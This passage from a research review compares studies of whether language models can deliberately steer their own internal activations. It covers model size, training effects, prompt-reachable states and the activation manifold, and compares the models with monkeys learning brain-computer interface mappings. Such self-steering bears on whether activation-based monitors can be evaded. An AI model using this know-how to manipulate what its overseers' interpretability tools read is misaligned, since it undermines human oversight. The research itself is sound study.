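The findings on model size conflict. Ji-An and colleagues found stronger control in larger models. Lindsey found the basic effect in models of all capabilities. In Kowalski and colleagues' results, size doesn't predict the score: the rank correlation between parameter count and score across the 25 models works out at about −0.33, which is compatible with no relation at all. The contrast is clearest for Llama. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in the model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion, whereas in the benchmark Llama 3.1 8B comes first and Llama 3.3 70B is in the middle. (The two 70B models are different versions, so this isn't an exact contradiction.)

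A difference between the tasks probably explains this. In Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, the model first had to work out from examples what the labels meant, and larger models are generally better at learning from examples. In the benchmark, the instruction names the concept, so larger models lose this advantage. If this explanation is right, size helps a model identify the target more than it helps the model move its activations. One could test this by naming the target in Ji-An and colleagues' task, for example by asking the model to think about moral behaviour while it reads the supplied sentence. The difference between large and small models should then shrink.

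Aoki and colleagues' results fit neither pattern well, because Qwen3-8B produced three times as many significant results as Qwen3-32B. The effects are so small and inconsistent that this difference probably has little to do with model size.

Training seems to matter more. Within most families in the benchmark, newer models scored lower than older ones, and the two GPT-OSS models scored lowest of all. Kowalski and colleagues mention training for reasoning as a possible cause. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the benchmark measures only the answer. It would therefore miss the effect of an instruction to think about bread if that effect occurred in the reasoning text. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor control.

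### Changes without new weights

With fixed weights, a model can change its own state in only two ways. It can write text that leads to a different state, as in Ji-An and colleagues' explicit task. Its activations on the same text can also differ because of something earlier in the context, as in their implicit task and the copying experiments. All the resulting states are prompt-reachable.

In experiments, models can raise the activation of a named concept while writing about something else, adjust its strength in steps, and place it roughly in one part of a sentence. They can also shift their activations along a direction illustrated by labelled examples, mostly when the direction has a clear meaning or accounts for much of the variance. They can't confine a change to one layer, and only a few models push a concept's activation noticeably below its usual level.

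None of these experiments measured how far the shifted activations were from the activation manifold. Ji-An and colleagues argue that their method, unlike direct editing, preserves the model's natural distribution. The method does keep activations reachable, but they can still be atypical, since Llama 3.1 70B reached values beyond the usual range. Shifting an activation along one direction can move it off the manifold even when the concept and the sentence each occur in ordinary text, because the combination may be rare.

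The monkeys learned within-manifold mappings from the cursor's movements alone, in a few hundred trials. The four models that Aoki and colleagues tested did not reliably do the equivalent in 50 turns. The comparison favours the monkeys because they had more trials and the connections in their brains could change as they practised.
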